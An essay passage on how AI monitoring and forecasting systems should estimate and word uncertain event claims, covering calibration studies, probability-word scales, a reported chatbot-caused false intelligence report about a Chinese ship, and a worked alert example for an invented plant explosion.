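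*AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that most winning bots in the autumn 2025 Metaculus tournament averaged several forecasts. Among the winners, 40% of the top 15 calculated base rates explicitly, compared with 7% of the bottom half. The survey can't show that these habits caused the bots' success.

Capping extreme probabilities would be a mistake for rare events, although it was another habit associated with higher scores. If a system checks 10,000 topics every hour and can't give any of them a probability below 1%, its probabilities imply at least 100 events an hour.

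A language model can also improve a forecast from another source. In *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026), the best model alone had a Brier score of 0.095 on 4,974 questions, worse than the 0.076 of a calibrated external forecast. Combining the two, with the model weighted by its past competence, gave a score of 0.073, about 3% better than the external forecast alone. Operators could try combining a counter's probability with a model's reading of the posts in the same way.

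Developers who can retrain the model can reward calibration directly. Xuan and colleagues trained search agents with a reward of at least 1 for a correct answer, which rose with the agent's stated confidence. Wrong answers incurred a penalty that grew with the square of that confidence. This training reduced expected calibration error by up to 68% compared with the usual methods, and accuracy stayed competitive.

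### Detecting an event or warning of it

A system can have excellent scores and still raise the alarm too late. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues show this in *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026), using language models that get stuck repeating themselves. They set each monitor's threshold on separate data so that at most 5% of healthy responses would trigger an alarm. With the threshold fixed, they compared the time of the first alarm with the time the repetition began.

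Every response that got stuck repeating itself ran to the length limit, so a rule that raised an alarm only at the limit separated failures from healthy responses almost perfectly but never gave advance warning. A monitor that read the internal activity of the model Mistral 7B caught 99% of failures, but only 26% of its first alarms on them came before the repetition began, compared with the 17% that would be expected from random alarms. On another model, Apertus 8B, the figures were 66% and 25%.

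A fire detector that reads each day's posts at midnight would have the same flaw. It could identify nearly every day with a large fire, because the press would already have covered the fire. To measure how much warning a detector gives, operators should fix the threshold in advance, count only the alerts that came before official or press confirmation, and compare the result with alerts sent at random times, since some of those will also be early by luck.

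## How should an uncertain event claim be worded?

A well-calibrated probability helps only if it reaches the people who have to act on the claim. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, that the military had planned to intercept the ship because of this intelligence.

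This case involved a chatbot's error rather than a spike in online chatter. According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, a special operations analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* describes the report as "formatted like any other", and commanders treated it as accurate.

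According to CNN's account, quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), armed personnel were preparing to board and military planes were in the air. Just before the planned operation, officials looked more closely at the report, found that the analyst had used AI, and discovered the mistake.

CNN's account comes from four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon has neither confirmed nor denied it. Europa Press' *EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia* (2026) quotes an official who said the department was committed to "rigorous verification" but declined to discuss specific reports. CNN couldn't find out what the ship was really carrying. TechSpot's *An AI hallucination nearly started a war between the US and China* says it is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or the government's own.

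The public accounts also don't establish whether the chatbot expressed any doubt. Any doubt it did express had disappeared by the time commanders acted. If it expressed none, the standard format made an unchecked answer look like a human analyst's work. With a first line such as "A chatbot inferred this from manifest data, and nobody has checked it", commanders would have known immediately what officials discovered only when the planes were in the air.

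### Words for probabilities

In 1951 US intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. A State Department official took the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording, and their estimates ranged from 20% to 80%.

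Kent proposed giving each phrase a fixed range. US intelligence agencies now have such a scale in Intelligence Community Directive 203, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has another. The three scales don't agree:

| Probability | Kent | Directive 203 (2015) | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | Almost certainly not | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |
| 35% | Probably not | Unlikely | About as likely as not |
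| 57% | Chances about even | Likely | About as likely as not |
| 85% | Probable | Very likely | Likely |
| 92% | Almost certain | Very likely | Very likely |

All three scales work badly for rare events. The alert with an 8.3% chance of being true was well worth sending to an outbreak analyst, but one who reads "almost certainly not" will probably ignore it. Directive 203's lowest category covers 1% to 5%, so the scale has no terms to distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000.

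Readers don't keep to the official ranges either. In a 2009 study and a 2014 one that covered 24 countries, David Budescu and colleagues asked people what probabilities they thought sentences from the IPCC's reports were meant to convey. The answers were typically too close to 50%. People took "very likely" to mean less than the panel's minimum of 90%, and "very unlikely" to mean more than its maximum of 10%. Access to the panel's definitions didn't solve the problem. Answers came closer to the definitions when the sentence itself included the range, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", but many were still outside it.

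Misreading a probability phrase matters most when the probability is low. If a system writes "very unlikely" for 2% and the reader understands 20%, the reader's estimate is ten times too high. The safest wording therefore includes the number, with or without a phrase beside it.

Directive 203 also requires analysts to separate the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgements. It forbids them to combine a level of confidence and a likelihood in one sentence, because readers confuse the two. Confidence concerns the quality of the evidence. An analyst can be highly confident that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but may have little evidence for putting the chance of an explosion at 50%.

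### How language models use these words, and how people react

Language models both write and interpret phrases such as "likely". In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024), Catarina Belém and colleagues asked people and ten models what probability a speaker had in mind when using such phrases. Most of the models gave answers similar to people's. But the models' answers depended much more on whether the speaker's statement was true, so their prior knowledge was affecting their estimates of the speaker's confidence.

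This could lead an agent to count the base rate twice when it reads another agent's alert. For example, the agent writing the alert might already have allowed for how rare explosions are when it says one is "likely". The agent reading it might then interpret "likely" as 30% because explosions are rare. Giving the probability as a number reduces the risk of this error.

Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues found in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) that models seldom expressed uncertainty unless asked to. When asked, they were still overconfident, and on average 47% of their confident answers were wrong. Current models are much more accurate, but the study's finding about users may be less outdated. People relied heavily on answers that contained no expression of confidence, so leaving out a hedge has much the same effect as claiming to be sure.

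Hedges can make people more careful about accepting an AI's answers. In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but…", participants agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Impersonal wording ("It's not clear, but…") had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

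Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that longer explanations from a language model made people more confident in its answers, even when the extra text didn't make the answers more accurate. A full-length intelligence report might well be more convincing than the chatbot answer it came from just because it is longer.

People may also stop checking the AI's claims. Defense One (2026) reports that Wharton researchers found language model users spending less and less time examining the results, and relying on the AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong. Careful wording can't fully prevent this. Someone should have to check the original evidence before an operation as serious as boarding a ship can start, however certain the report sounds.

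### Signals and events

Disease surveillance teams call a report a "signal" until someone confirms it as an "event". Using a separate noun preserves the uncertainty better than adding an adjective, because someone who shortens "possible outbreak" may well drop the word "possible".

If experts at the European disease agency had called every signal an event when they tested epitweetr, they would have made 114 false claims in six weeks.

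The vocabulary helps only if everyone uses it the same way. Espinosa and colleagues define a signal as an alert that seemed to meet the agency's criteria, but elsewhere in the paper they call every count above the threshold a signal. The tool produced 448 signals by the first definition and 11,313 by the second.

A monitoring agent can use the same distinction by recording a claim's status, meaning what someone has done to check it, separately from its probability. An unconfirmed claim is still a signal, even at 95% probability. The agent should be able to change the status only by recording a confirmation from a named outside source. In the ship case, the second use of AI made the claim look more official although nobody had checked it since the first use.

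Epitweetr's emails are also worth copying because they gave the settings that had produced each alert, along with the date and hour, so a recipient could see how strict the threshold was.

### One alert, written badly and well

In an invented example, a chemical plant at Northfield has an explosion in one of every 100,000 hours. By 14:20, a monitoring agent has found 212 posts about a bang or smoke near the plant. It traces them and concludes that four are separate first-hand accounts and the other 208 repeat or discuss other posts. If each independent witness multiplies the odds of an explosion by 15, four witnesses raise the probability to 34%.

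A bad alert might read:

> BREAKING: Explosion at Northfield chemical plant. More than 200 people have reported a blast and smoke. Emergency services are responding.

The first sentence presents a one-in-three chance as a fact. The second turns 212 posts into more than 200 witnesses. Nothing in the posts supports the last sentence, which is a stock phrase of the kind Grok added to its story about Klay Thompson. The alert also doesn't include a time, so someone who sees it the next morning may think the plant has just exploded.

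A better version is longer:

> An explosion may have occurred at Northfield chemical plant shortly after 14:00 on 5 March (unconfirmed, about a 1 in 3 chance). By 14:20, there were 212 posts about a bang or smoke near the plant, where two would be normal. Four appear to be independent first-hand accounts, and the others repeat or discuss them. The explosion is an inference from these posts, which blasting at the nearby quarry would also explain. No official source has confirmed or denied an explosion. A fifth independent witness would raise the estimate to about 88%, but if two of the four accounts share a source, it falls to about 3%. The fire brigade's answer would probably settle the question. The next update will be at 14:35, or as soon as the fire brigade replies.

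When an alert separates what the agent observed from what it inferred, recipients can correct the inference. The fire brigade's duty officer may know that the quarry was blasting at 14:00, which the agent could not have known. The officer can then dismiss the alert without doubting that the posts exist.

The alert should include the number of independent sources because the probability depends heavily on it. One more witness would raise the estimate from 34% to 88%, and one fewer would lower it to 3%. Because the estimate is this sensitive, "about 1 in 3" is better in the first line than "34%", which suggests more precision than the evidence has. The exact value can go in the agent's records, where it is needed for testing calibration.

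The alert needs two times, one for the supposed explosion and one for the evidence. The time of the next update is also useful, because without it a recipient who hears nothing by 15:00 can't tell whether the agent has found nothing new or has stopped working.

At this probability, the earlier rule about consequences would favour sending the alert privately to the fire brigade over publishing it. A public version would need the same first line but could be shorter.

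### When others shorten the claim

Few people will read the whole alert. A phone may display only its first few words, and another system may reduce it to one line of a daily summary.

The coverage of the ship story shows how easily details change. CNN wrote that officials had examined a report by a special operations analyst and found that AI had helped produce it. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* instead credited that discovery to the analyst, who had made the mistake. One anonymous source had told CNN that the report "almost started a war". TechSpot's headline presents that opinion as a fact, and the line below it says the military nearly attacked the ship, though CNN had described a plan to board it. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), a shorter story from the news agency AFP, did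 better by attributing the account to CNN and noting that CNN hadn't specified the real cargo.

Language models make similar changes. Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee (2025) compared summaries of scientific research and found that those written by language models were nearly five times as likely as those written by humans to contain broad generalisations. Asking the models to be accurate didn't help. The models they tested are no longer current, but the risk of losing a claim's stated probability grows each time the claim is summarised. If each summary has an 80% chance of keeping that probability, the chance that it's still there after three summaries in a row is about 51%.

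Several precautions improve these odds:

- Put the uncertainty before the event. If a phone cuts off "Explosion at Northfield chemical plant, about a 1 in 3 chance", the reader may see only the explosion. With the order reversed, the reader sees "Unconfirmed" first.
- Keep the probability, status and time in separate data fields as well as in the text, and have ordinary code copy them into any summary. A language model can then rewrite the description without touching the number.
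- Give each claim an identifier. An agent that receives five summaries of the Northfield alert will otherwise be tempted to treat them as five reports.
- Set an expiry time. A 1 in 3 chance at 14:20 could be badly out of date by 18:00.

Operators can test this before an emergency by sending invented alerts through the systems that will summarise them and counting how often the summaries keep the original probability.

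### Corrections

By 14:35 the fire brigade may have replied that the noise came from the quarry. The agent then has to tell everyone who received the alert, starting with those who may already be acting on it, and ask them to tell anyone they forwarded it to. It can do this only if it has kept a list of recipients, which should include other AI systems. If a false intelligence report stays in a database, another chatbot could find it in a search and cite it as a formal document.

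It is better to leave the original alert in place, with the correction at the top, than to delete it. Deleting it doesn't remove copies, and people who look for the alert later will find no explanation.

People may keep using false information even after they read a correction. In *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994), Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had participants read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. Participants first read that oil paint and gas cylinders had been in a closet, then later read a correction that the closet had been empty. Many remembered the correction but still blamed the paint and gas when they answered questions about the fire. The false detail had less influence when the messages offered another cause, such as arson.

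The Northfield correction should therefore give the cause: "There was no explosion at the chemical plant. The noise came from blasting at the quarry." A correction that only denies the explosion leaves the bang unexplained. If nobody knows the cause, though, the agent shouldn't invent one to make the correction more convincing.

An update, which reports new evidence, is different from a correction, which admits an error. Claims given a 1 in 3 chance should prove false about two times in three, so the better alert was not a mistake just because the plant didn't explode. The agent can issue an update saying that new evidence has ruled out the explosion. The bad alert needs a correction whatever happened at the plant, because it claimed more than 200 witnesses and an emergency response without evidence for either. Operators who use one label for both either hide their errors or make reasonable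 estimates look like errors.

### Doesn't constant hedging tell readers nothing?

If a system writes "there may have been an explosion" whether the probability is 2% or 90%, readers can't tell how likely the explosion is, which is what they most need to know. If every alert contains the word "may", they will soon learn to skip it.

But that objection applies only when every claim gets the same hedge. A probability that changes with the evidence helps people decide which alert to check first. Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues (2018) rounded forecasts from a large geopolitical tournament to a few broad categories, like those behind official probability words. Even this modest loss of detail made the forecasts less accurate, and the best forecasters lost the most accuracy.

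Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested whether admitting uncertainty lowers readers' trust, with figures such as unemployment, including in a BBC News article. A numerical range lowered trust only slightly, while a vague statement that the true figure could be higher or lower lowered it more. In the road-salting experiment on false alarms, people were also more willing to follow advice when it came with a probability.

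An agent can also avoid needless hedging. If it has counted 212 posts, it doesn't need to write that there "may" be 212. It can leave out possibilities too unlikely to matter to the recipient. If the fire brigade confirms an explosion at 14:30, the next alert should begin "The fire brigade has confirmed an explosion at Northfield chemical plant". If it still began with "possible explosion", people living nearby might wait for a confirmation that had already come.
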